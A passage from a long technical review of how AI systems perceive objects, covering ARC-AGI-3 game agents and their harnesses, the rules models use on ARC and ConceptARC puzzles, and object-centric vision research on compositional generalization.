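Here h is a human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, so confusion at the start lowers the score sharply, though thinking does not lower it.

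*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines success in these games. The evidence includes a test on the first level of ls20, a maze game in which the player moves a small square. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro this level in four ways. The human baseline was about 10 actions.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Raw grid of numbers | 200–300, without reaching the goal |
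| Image | 12–24 |
| Image and a breakdown of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

Under the scoring formula, 24 actions would earn 17% of the credit, 12 would earn 69%, and 6 would earn the maximum of 115%. If the result is typical, changing only the input format raises a failing score to a respectable one.

There is little reason to assume this result is typical. Banwait ran each condition once, on one level of one game, and doesn't explain how a single run could produce a range such as 12 to 24. The difference between hundreds of actions and a couple of dozen is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences could easily be chance. The final improvement also came from running code, which helps a model search for a route as well as parse the grid.

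In another test, on a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 actions once Banwait added a description of what each object was and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along. But the description included the rules that players are supposed to discover, so the test doesn't show whether the model had trouble perceiving the objects or learning how they behave.

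### Finding objects and knowing what they do

Banwait's system, Sarbloh, uses two definitions of an object at once. The first is a region of a single colour whose cells share edges. The second joins cells of different colours that touch at edges or corners. Sarbloh needs the second because the player's square in ls20 is orange and blue, and the first would split it into two objects.

The program matches objects from frame to frame, so a shape keeps its label when it moves. It also computes relations such as which objects the player can reach, which shapes enclose a space, and which are rotated copies of others. The grid fully determines these relations, but there can be too many to report. In the first frame of one game, 792 pairs of objects were aligned. Sarbloh therefore limits its report to 20 lines and divides them among different kinds of relation.

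To choose a format, Banwait graded nine presentations of two opening frames on how clearly they conveyed the basics of play, including which object was the player, what the goal was, and how the level could be won. A text version with the full grid and a correct list of connected components scored 3 out of 28. A version that guessed each object's role scored 20, and one that combined the guesses with computed relations scored 25. The scoring favours presentations that name roles, but the correct list of objects still conveyed almost nothing about how to play.

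In 23 games that Banwait had not used to design the program, its guesses were often wrong. It picked the right player in 6 of 14 cases and the right clickable objects in 7 of 29. Sarbloh labels these as guesses and suggests one action to test each, such as pressing an arrow key to see whether the supposed player moves.

Sending models less information could also mislead them. When Banwait sent only the cells that had changed, models often missed effects in distant parts of the screen and concluded that an action had done nothing. In ls20, for example, stepping on a switch changes an icon far from the player, and models need the whole frame to connect the two.

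Two full runs on the 25 public games come closest to measuring the effect of the extra structure. Given only the plain image and a grid of letters, the model completed 143 levels and scored 59.4%. With the extra structure, it completed 138 levels and scored 63.5%. The runs also differed in other ways, and Banwait says the comparison does not measure the effect of perception. If object information were the main limit on this model, the difference would probably be larger.

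Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the run without added structure to "perceptual misinduction". That percentage is just the share of points lost on levels the model never completed. The term covers any wrong belief about what an object is or does, so it includes mistakes about the rules of a game as well as mistakes in seeing it.

### Memory as a rival explanation

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined 160 replays by two earlier models that had scored below 1%. The most common failure was to identify what an action did without turning it into a useful rule. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined them to aim the container and reproduce the target picture. In another game, GPT-5.5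 correctly described two target outlines and a second character it could control, but never made a plan based on them.

In these cases the models had identified the relevant objects and still failed. Other failures began with a misleading resemblance. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. This is a mistake about both what the shapes are and what they do.

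The models may have failed to combine their observations because they could no longer access them. ARC-AGI-3 uses a harness, a program that passes each frame to the model and the model's actions to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

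The text format made this worse. If each cell and line break takes one character, a full frame takes 64 × 65, or 4,160 characters, and the harness could hold about 42 frames. A player that needed hundreds of actions would lose its early discoveries. A long text format can therefore hurt even a model that reads every frame correctly.

OpenAI changed the harness to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and to summarize older messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. It received frames as text both before and after the change, so input format can't explain the improvement. At least part of the earlier failure was due to lost memory.

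The effect of the harness was even clearer with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra's best score at any level of reasoning effort was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both harnesses, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%.

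The gap between Astra's score and GPT-5.6 Sol's suggests that Astra itself was much better at the games, although Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries when it scored 38.3%, but it played the public games rather than the semi-private ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state.

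### Scores and inputs compared

The scores of different systems also show no simple link between input format and success. Arcgentica and Prime Agent, whose scores come from Banwait's comparison, both let a language model read the grid as an array of numbers in Python and write its own programs to analyse it.

| System | Input | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Text | Public | 13.3 |
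| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning retained | Text | Public | 38.3 |
| Arcgentica with Claude Opus 4.6 | Number array and code | Public | 36.1 |
| Prime Agent with Claude Opus 5 | Number array and code | Public | 95.5 |
| Sarbloh, no added structure | Image, letter grid and code | Public | 59.4 |
| Sarbloh, added structure | Annotated map, relations, letter grid and code | Public | 63.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | Not specified | Semi-private | 62.7 |
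| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | Not specified | Semi-private | 99.9 |

The systems use different models and have different amounts of time and computing power, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one input. But Prime Agent scored 95.5% without receiving a ready-made list of objects, which rules out the strong version of the perception claim. A model that can run code can find objects itself by using flood fill on the grid's numbers, and it can try different definitions of an object.

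Writing code helps a model only if it can identify what to look for. Banwait first adapted Prime Agent to models with downloadable weights that could run on a single graphics processor. This version scored at most 0.27 on the hidden competition games. The model wrote competent code, but Banwait judged that it could not parse the scenes.

Later changes to Sarbloh give a rough idea of what helped such a model. Faster text generation and a series of other changes brought the hidden score to 5.14, a better way to act through code raised it to 5.65, and improved handling of long conversations raised it to 6.06. Adding lasting notes on goals, plans and findings brought it to 10.98. The score reached 16.53 when Banwait added the full perception program and made further changes to the system's memory, so the system had reached about two thirds of its final score before the full perception program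 was added. A direct test of the dispute would keep one model's memory and tools fixed, vary only the input format, and repeat the comparison over many games.

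## Whether correct grid answers rest on objects

The best models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles and of their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. But a correct answer is only a grid of coloured cells, and a solver may reach it by a different rule from the one the designer intended. Researchers have to examine the rule a solver used to find out whether it involved objects.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

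Chollet's 2019 collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 and keeps the same format. Its designers left out puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. People can still solve every puzzle without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

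In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest scores, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten of the entries since June 2026 have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes them, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

Competition entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, started much lower. The best 2025 entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

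### Solvers that write programs

One of the top-ranked 2026 entries solves puzzles by writing code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes several independent agents, all running an open language model. Each agent writes and tests programs in its own workspace that turn input grids into output grids. A refiner then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

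A solver for ARC-AGI-1, described in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), shows how such a system can choose between programs:

1. A language model receives the example pairs and notes from an earlier exploration of the puzzle. It describes the rule in words and writes a Python function that carries it out.
2. The system collects several such functions and ranks them by how many of the example outputs they reproduce exactly. If two functions tie, the earlier one ranks higher.
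3. It merges functions that give the same answer for the test grid and keeps the highest-ranked of them.
4. It submits the answers of the top few functions that remain.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a similar solver, from the company Poetiq, that runs the model's code, fixes errors and combines several runs.

Objects enter such a program when it groups cells. ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, includes one in which the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A program for it could contain these two lines:

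```
shapes = connected_shapes(grid)
keep = sorted(shapes, key=top_row)[1:-1]
```

The first line uses flood fill to list the connected shapes. The second sorts them from top to bottom and drops the first and last. (The model would also have to write the helper functions `connected_shapes` and `top_row`.) After the first line, the program can treat each shape as a single item with its own size, colour and position, which makes individuation and binding explicit in the code.

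Some solvers always start from objects. *ARCANA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turns each grid into a graph of objects, proposes programs and checks them on the examples. AlexNot, built by Case and Danger, has no neural network. It searches for programs that describe the examples as compactly as possible, guided by pattern-matchers for core-knowledge concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using only about 30 seconds of processor time on each. This score is far below those of the leading entries, so a fixed set of core-knowledge concepts doesn't seem to be enough for these puzzles.

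The selection procedure doesn't favour programs that use objects, because the ranking only counts matching grids. A program that works cell by cell ranks as high as one that groups cells into shapes if both reproduce the examples. ARC Prize also accepts two attempts at each puzzle, so if two programs fit the examples but produce different test grids, a system can submit both grids and get full credit when either is right.

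### One puzzle and three rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for a rule in words as well as a grid. For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, the models received each grid as rows of digits and gave three different rules:

- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, as the designers intended.
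- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the connected shapes by number of cells, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two.
- OpenAI's o3 removed every shape of the smallest size.

The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so their order should not matter. The invented grids below show how a rule based on that order can still fit the examples. The intended rule always removes the top and bottom shapes.

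| Grid | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 cells, colour 2 | 6 cells, colour 4 | 3 cells, colour 1 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| Example B | 4 cells, colour 1 | 4 cells, colour 8 | 4 cells, colour 3 | Top and bottom | All three |
| Test | 5 cells, colour 2 | 3 cells, colour 6 | 5 cells, colour 4 | Top and middle | Middle |

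Gemini's rule fits both examples but fails on the test, while o3's rule fails on example B. In the real puzzle, too, Gemini's rule fit all the examples but led to a wrong grid, and o3's rule didn't fit them all.

A preference for short programs would not have helped here, because the program for Gemini's rule differs from the intended program only in its second line, `keep = sorted(shapes, key=size_then_colour)[2:]`, which is about as short as the intended line.

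Both mistaken rules also begin by finding connected shapes. These models identified the individual objects but then selected them by the wrong property, so an unintended rule can still rely on objects.

Accidental fits are common when there are few examples. In another ConceptARC puzzle, o3 identified the odd colour by its higher number, which happened to be higher in both examples. If the colour numbers were random, this would happen by chance one time in four. A solver that considers m unrelated features, each with the same chance of fitting, will find at least one accidental rule with probability

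1 − (3/4)ᵐ

For ten features this is about 94%. So a system that generates many programs and keeps those that fit will tend to keep some that fit by accident.

### The rules behind the right answers

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with 30 test grids for each, or 480 tasks in all. With medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks when given the grids as text. People in an earlier study solved 73% when given the grids as images.

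Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the examples but doesn't capture that concept, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. The table covers runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. Its last four columns break down the correct grids.

| Solver | Tasks solved (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) | Unclassified (%) |
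|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 scored best in the runs without Python, where the share was about 32%.

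The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those answers out raises the human share to about 9%. If all of them had rested on unintended or wrong rules, the share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people can easily find a good solution and explain it vaguely, but the size of the gap between people and o3 depends on how many of those answers rested on such rules. The earlier study also did not collect rules from people who got the grid wrong.

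The puzzles also took different forms for people and models. People looked at coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the order of the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to read digits. They argue that a high score on the text version doesn't establish humanlike abstraction, and the human comparison matters less for that argument.

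A stated rule may also differ from what the model did to produce its grid. For o3, the stated rule matched the grid in 98.1% of the text tasks that the team could assess. This agreement rules out explanations unrelated to the answer, but it can't show which of two rules the model used when both produce the same grid, as they often do when an unintended rule gives the right answer.

Whether a rule counts as intended or unintended is partly a matter of judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. One of Gemini's rules for "inside and outside" erased magenta cells that touched an empty area connected to the border of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it checks neighbouring cells instead of identifying a container. But a region is enclosed exactly when no path leads from it to the border, so the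 rule comes close to defining the concept.

The "top and bottom" puzzles with overlapping shapes require a solver to see that one shape continues behind another. Of the models' rules that fitted the examples in these puzzles, 71% were unintended. In one puzzle, Claude chose the colour that filled the lowest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle around it). A partly covered shape tends to fill a low share of its box, but so does an uncovered L.

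The models also did badly at cleaning up noise, which involves telling an object from stray cells. Given the grids as text, o3 solved 46.7% of these puzzles, while people solved 89%. In one of them, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its four neighbours, without identifying the object that the noise covered.

### Newer models and changed symbols

The three models date from 2025. Beger and colleagues did not repeat the classification with newer ones, but their figures allow a rough estimate for those models because unintended rules often produce wrong grids. Across all 480 text tasks, o3's intended rules led to a correct grid about 96% of the time, and its unintended rules about 55%.

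Suppose unintended rules also work 55% of the time on ARC-AGI-2 and intended rules never fail. If a model uses unintended rules for a share x of the puzzles, its score is 1 − 0.45x. A score of 95.8% would then mean that the model uses unintended rules on at most about 9% of puzzles. This estimate is rough, since the puzzles differ and models get two attempts at each, but it suggests that the best current models rely on unintended rules less than o3 did.

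Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment on GPT-5.2, a model between o3 and the current ones. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every object and rule unchanged. The table shows the average of two runs:

| Puzzles | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0 | 65.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0 | 15.1 |

They suspect that training on ARC puzzles fitted the model to the usual digits, and that it may have used numerical shortcuts. Long rows of symbols could also be harder for a language model to read, in which case the drop would not reflect a change in the rules it found. A fairer test would shuffle which digit stands for which colour, which would keep the familiar characters but break any rule that depends on numerical order. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in symbols, so shortcuts based on digits can't account for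 most of its success there.

### Words for objects and words for cells

Beger and colleagues measured how often rules refer to objects by counting how many contained an object term and how many contained a grid term. The 12 object terms include "object", "shape", "line", "square" and "rectangle". The 11 grid terms include "cell", "pixel", "row", "column" and "value". They checked 2,456 rules from people, 363 from o3, 290 from Gemini and 261 from Claude, all for correct grids. People's rules were substantially more likely than the models' to contain an object term, and less likely to contain a grid term.

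The lists are a crude measure. Claude's rule for the top and bottom objects is the intended one, but it contains no object term because "region" is not on the list. Gemini's unintended rule does contain an object term, "shapes". People may also write "square" when they mean a single cell. A model that receives rows of digits has good reason to write about rows and values, even if it has found the objects.

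Comparing the models' rules with each other avoids the difference in input. The models used object terms notably less often in rules that missed the intended concept than in rules that captured it, while people used them about as often in both.

### Right rules and wrong grids on images

With images, the gap reversed, and the models gave the intended rule more often than the correct grid. The rates were 40.0% for rules and 29.2% for grids with o3, 23.5% and 5.8% with Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% with Claude.

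The difference of about 11 points for o3 is the net result of two opposite mismatches. In about 20% of tasks, o3 gave the intended rule but a wrong grid. In about 9%, it gave a correct grid without the intended rule. Accuracy on images therefore understates how often o3 understood a puzzle, but it also includes some correct grids that don't reflect understanding.

Many failures came from reading or writing the grid inexactly. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49.1% of o3's answers and 77.3% of Gemini's. The models misjudged the size of the grid, placed objects slightly wrong or gave a colour the wrong number. A model can state that the top and bottom objects disappear with only a rough idea of where they are, but its answer must have every cell right.

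The effect of Python supports this explanation. Without it, o3 solved 5.6% of the image tasks, although it stated the intended rule in about 30% of them. When o3 could use Python to analyse images with computer vision software, the share of correct grids rose by nearly 24 percentage points, but the share of intended rules rose by only about 10. The code seems to have helped more with locating cells exactly than with finding the rule.

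### A larger set of concept puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so models may have seen its puzzles in training. Each puzzle also has only three tests, so a shallow rule can pass them all by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each new puzzle has three examples and ten tests.

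A program generates the puzzles from three components. A layout places objects on the grid, a selector picks some of them, and an action changes the selected ones. In one puzzle, the layout is a hollow rectangle with markers around it, the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle, and the action turns them green. The puzzles are therefore defined in terms of objects, whether or not a solver uses them.

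The best of the models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.48%. It was much better at placing things than at comparing or counting them:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B (%) |
|---|---|
| Centre | 83.27 |
| Extend to boundary | 80.73 |
| Above and below | 73.40 |
| Order | 40.27 |
| Same and different | 36.27 |
| Count | 33.30 |

The low score for counting may partly reflect how a solver must show the answer. Counting was one of o3's better concepts on the original ConceptARC, where it got 80% correct from text and people got 61%. Solvers of those puzzles typically show the count as a separate bar, whereas in the new ones they draw coloured stripes over the grid, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest may be harder and less familiar.

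Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten tests in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. In about 70% of puzzles, then, it solved some tests but not others. This pattern would result if the model had found a rule that only partly matched the intended one.

Mistakes in applying the right rule could produce the same pattern. A model that has the right rule but makes a mistake on 10% of grids will get all ten grids right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The consistency score therefore depends on both whether the model has the right rule and how accurately it applies it, and Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' stated rules to separate the two.

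To test whether more examples help, they trained VARC, the vision network for ARC described earlier, on the examples from all 1,600 puzzles, without its usual extra training on each new puzzle. With three examples per puzzle, VARC averaged 17.59% and solved all ten tests in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it averaged 77.4% and solved all ten in 58.3%. More examples rule out more of the rules that fit only by accident, but they also give the network more practice at the right one.

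All the pretrained models in the study have downloadable weights, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size as the study's winner, scores 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's list, less than half of GPT-6.2's score.

### Clusters by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at what the models' activations have in common across puzzles. They recorded the activations h at the end of the third example, when a model has enough information to infer the rule, and averaged them over eight sets of examples for the same puzzle. They then calculated how often two puzzles with the same label are closer together than two with different labels:

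P(d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ))

Here d is the distance between two puzzles' activations. Puzzle j has the same label as puzzle i, and puzzle k has a different one. If the label makes no difference, the result is 50%.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. In layer 39, they grouped most strongly by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The figure was 73.4% for actions, 64.5% for concepts, 62.5% for layouts and 57.7% for selectors. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar-looking grids, the figure for actions fell by less than two points, so visible similarities explain little of the grouping by action.

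This qualifies the view that models work with digits and cells. A model that represents removal similarly across many different scenes has an abstraction that extends beyond any single puzzle, even if the rule it writes down is not the intended one. But the groups are weaker evidence that the model represents objects, because removing a shape and erasing unrelated cells could produce similar activations. The analysis doesn't test whether the model treats the cells of a shape as one thing.

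The low figure for selectors also fits the mistake in the first puzzle, where Gemini chose the right action, removing two shapes, but removed the wrong ones. The match is only suggestive, because the activations come from a different model and information about the selector may be stored at other points in the text. Mondorf and colleagues also describe the link between the groups and the models' answers as correlational. They propose shifting a puzzle's activations towards one group, such as the one for moving objects, to see whether the model's answer changes to match.

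## Whether object representations improve generalization

Researchers build object representations into networks partly because they expect them to help with compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar objects, features or operations. For example, they expect a network that has learned to recognize cups and lemons separately to recognize both in its first picture of a lemon beside a cup.

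### The argument from combinations

Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 different objects. A scene can contain any of 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of different objects, or any of 161,700 sets of three. A network that learns each scene as a whole would need examples of a large share of these. But if a network gives each object its own representation and processes all of them with the same weights, whatever it learns about a green star in one picture applies to green stars in every other picture. Fifty pictures with two objects each, about 1% of the pairs, could include all 100 objects.

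A network that represents colour and shape separately could have even less to learn, because it would need only ten colours and ten shapes. Slots alone don't provide this separation, since a slot is a list of numbers and a network could encode red squares and blue squares in unrelated ways. Handling a new pair of familiar objects is therefore a different ability from handling an object with a new pair of features.

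For new pairs of features, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that a few examples can be enough. Their main condition is that the embedding of an object is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. A network that has seen three of four combinations can then work out the last:

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) − u(red, circle) + u(red, square)

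If the vectors for the colours and shapes are also sufficiently independent, two examples of each colour and each shape are enough. Here, that means 20 well-chosen objects out of 100. The condition concerns how a network encodes features, so a network without slots can meet it too.

The claim that object representations improve generalization can mean that dividing a scene into objects helps, whatever the method, or that slots in particular help. It can also mean that either still helps a system with a large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, whose embeddings already contain much of the grouping.

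### Conditions for a proof

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, worked out when a slot-based network is certain to handle new combinations of objects. Their network encodes an image into slots and rebuilds the image from them. The main conditions are:

- The training images show every state each object can be in, such as every position, size and colour, though not every combination of objects. The training scenes also form a convex set, so any scene midway between two of them belongs to the set as well.
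- Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, and the image contains enough information to recover every object.
- The decoder draws each slot separately and adds the results: f̂(z) = Σₖ φₖ(zₖ).
- The encoder recovers the right slots even from pictures of new combinations.

The proof has three steps. On the training images, accurate rebuilding and the condition on pixels ensure that each slot describes exactly one object. Because the decoder draws each slot without reference to the others, it will also draw a familiar object correctly beside any new neighbour. The encoder has no such guarantee, since it has learned only from familiar combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a training term:

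L = ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Here z′ combines slots from two training images. The decoder f̂ renders z′ as an image, the encoder ĝ maps that image back to slots, and training reduces the difference between these slots and z′.

They tested these conditions on pictures of two non-overlapping shapes, training only on a narrow band of combinations. The table shows scores on new combinations, with 1 being perfect. The first score measures how well the slots predict each object's true properties, and the second measures how well the network rebuilds the image. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

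| Version of slot attention | Object properties | Rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Decoder that adds separate drawings | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also trained on mixed slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Slot attention in its usual form doesn't guarantee this kind of generalization, even on very simple images. Its decoder applies a softmax across the slots' masks, so how it draws one object depends on the others. Changing the decoder helped little until the encoder also learned from mixed slots.

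Natural images break several of the conditions. When one car partly hides another, the pixels along their shared edge depend on both cars. Shadows and reflections also make a pixel depend on more than one object. An encoder cannot recover a completely hidden object from the image. No collection of photographs shows every object in every state. Wiedemer and colleagues excluded overlapping shapes from their experiments and acknowledge that the theory cannot adequately describe scenes in general.

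In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) built on a later extension of the theory that allows objects to affect one another's appearance in limited ways. They also trained two encoders from scratch on rendered scenes of animals. One used slot attention, and the other was a transformer whose slots didn't compete for parts of the image. They counted an image as correct only if all its labels were right.

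| New combination | Slot attention (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two animals that never overlap | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| Animal and texture | 53.2 | 64.8 |
| Animal and background | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Both encoders scored almost 100% on familiar combinations. Competition between slots made much less difference than whether a combination consisted of two animals or an animal and a background. The two animals occupied separate parts of the picture, as the original proof requires, but an animal always covers part of its background.

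### Cutting objects out of misleading backgrounds

A system can also isolate objects without slots. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, point out that ordinary segmentation programs now do this much better than slot-based models. On rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects, a program called HQES reached an mBO of 63.8 without training on such scenes, while FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also adjusts its pretrained encoder, reached 29.9. HQES learned from about 151,000 images with outlined objects, so its success doesn't show that a network can discover objects without labels.

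Rubinstein and colleagues used the masks in a procedure called OCCAM:

1. HQES or a slot-based network divides the image into masks.
2. The system places the contents of each mask on a grey background and enlarges them.
3. CLIP processes each of these pictures separately.
4. The system selects the picture most likely to show the main object, and CLIP classifies it.

They tested OCCAM on sets of images with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds pasted onto land scenes. They selected the main object in two ways. One used no labels and relied on the confidence of five CLIP models on each picture. The other chose the picture for which CLIP assigned the correct label the highest probability. The scores are percentages. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they cover only the group of images on which the method did worst.

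| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on the whole image | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, no label | 83.8 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES masks, no label | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, correct label | 92.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES masks, correct label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The last two rows overestimate practical performance, because CLIP in effect gets one attempt per mask and the correct label determines which attempt counts. Rubinstein and colleagues use this selection to measure the quality of the object representations and don't recommend it as a working method. When masks were selected without the label, HQES masks still improved three of the four scores, with a very large gain on ImageNet-D. On ImageNet-9, accuracy fell because the system often chose the wrong part of the picture.

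This is good evidence that isolating objects can help even a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP, if the system can identify which object matters. HQES masks did at least as well as FT-DINOSAUR's in every comparison, so the results don't favour slots.

The same method can test whether backgrounds cause errors. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings than on animals in their usual ones. After the researchers removed the backgrounds with HQES, the gap was still 8.5 points. Much of the original gap therefore seems to exist because the animals photographed in unusual surroundings were harder to recognize for other reasons.

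### New combinations of features

Misleading backgrounds test only one kind of generalization. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) reported that slot-based networks could also generalize to new combinations of an object's own properties, but they used simple images. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on three kinds of rendered scene.

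They reserved 20% of the possible objects, such as a particular shape in a particular size and material, for testing. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image. A transformer with two or five layers learned to answer the questions, using either DINOv2's 256 patch embeddings or the seven slots that DINOSAURv2 computes from them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about scenes made of the reserved objects. Its second column gives the share of possible objects that appeared in training.

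| Scenes | Objects in training | Two layers: patches | Two layers: slots | Five layers: patches | Five layers: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex | 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex | 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| MOVi-C | 80% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C | 20% | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With two layers, slots outperformed patches in every row, especially on CLEVRTex. Most of this advantage disappeared with five layers, and patches did better than slots when training was most varied. The larger network could apparently identify objects from the patch embeddings without slots.

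The slots' advantage with the small network didn't come merely from having fewer inputs. When Kapl and colleagues used a learned layer to compress the 256 patch embeddings into seven vectors, accuracy usually fell. Grouping them into seven clusters with k-means was worse still. However, the slot networks, unlike DINOv2, had also trained on each dataset's unlabelled images, which could account for some of the gain.

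Slots also required less computing. On Super-CLEVR, the third set of scenes, patches needed 1.5 times as much computing to match slots when training was most varied. With three times as much, patches finished 3.5 points ahead. These figures cover only the transformer that answers the questions, not the computing used to train the slots. Slots were more efficient with data as well. On the most varied MOVi-C set, the five-layer network did better with patches only when it had all 40,000 images.

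Kapl and colleagues trained another network on the true properties of every object to find out how much a perfect division into objects would help. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost 100% of questions about the reserved objects correctly when 80% of objects had appeared in training, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy when only 20% had appeared. Even a complete and correct list of objects therefore doesn't ensure that a network can handle new combinations of features.

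### Slots as input to language models

Kapl and colleagues trained a small new network to answer the questions, although a pretrained language model encoded them first. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, instead gave slots to pretrained language models in place of the usual patch embeddings. Training each vision-language model took up to 28 hours on eight A100 processors. As a lower limit, they also trained a model that received random noise instead of an image. These are percentages for Qwen2-7B:

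| Test | Noise | DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | DINOv2, 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether an object is present (POPE) | 65.1 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
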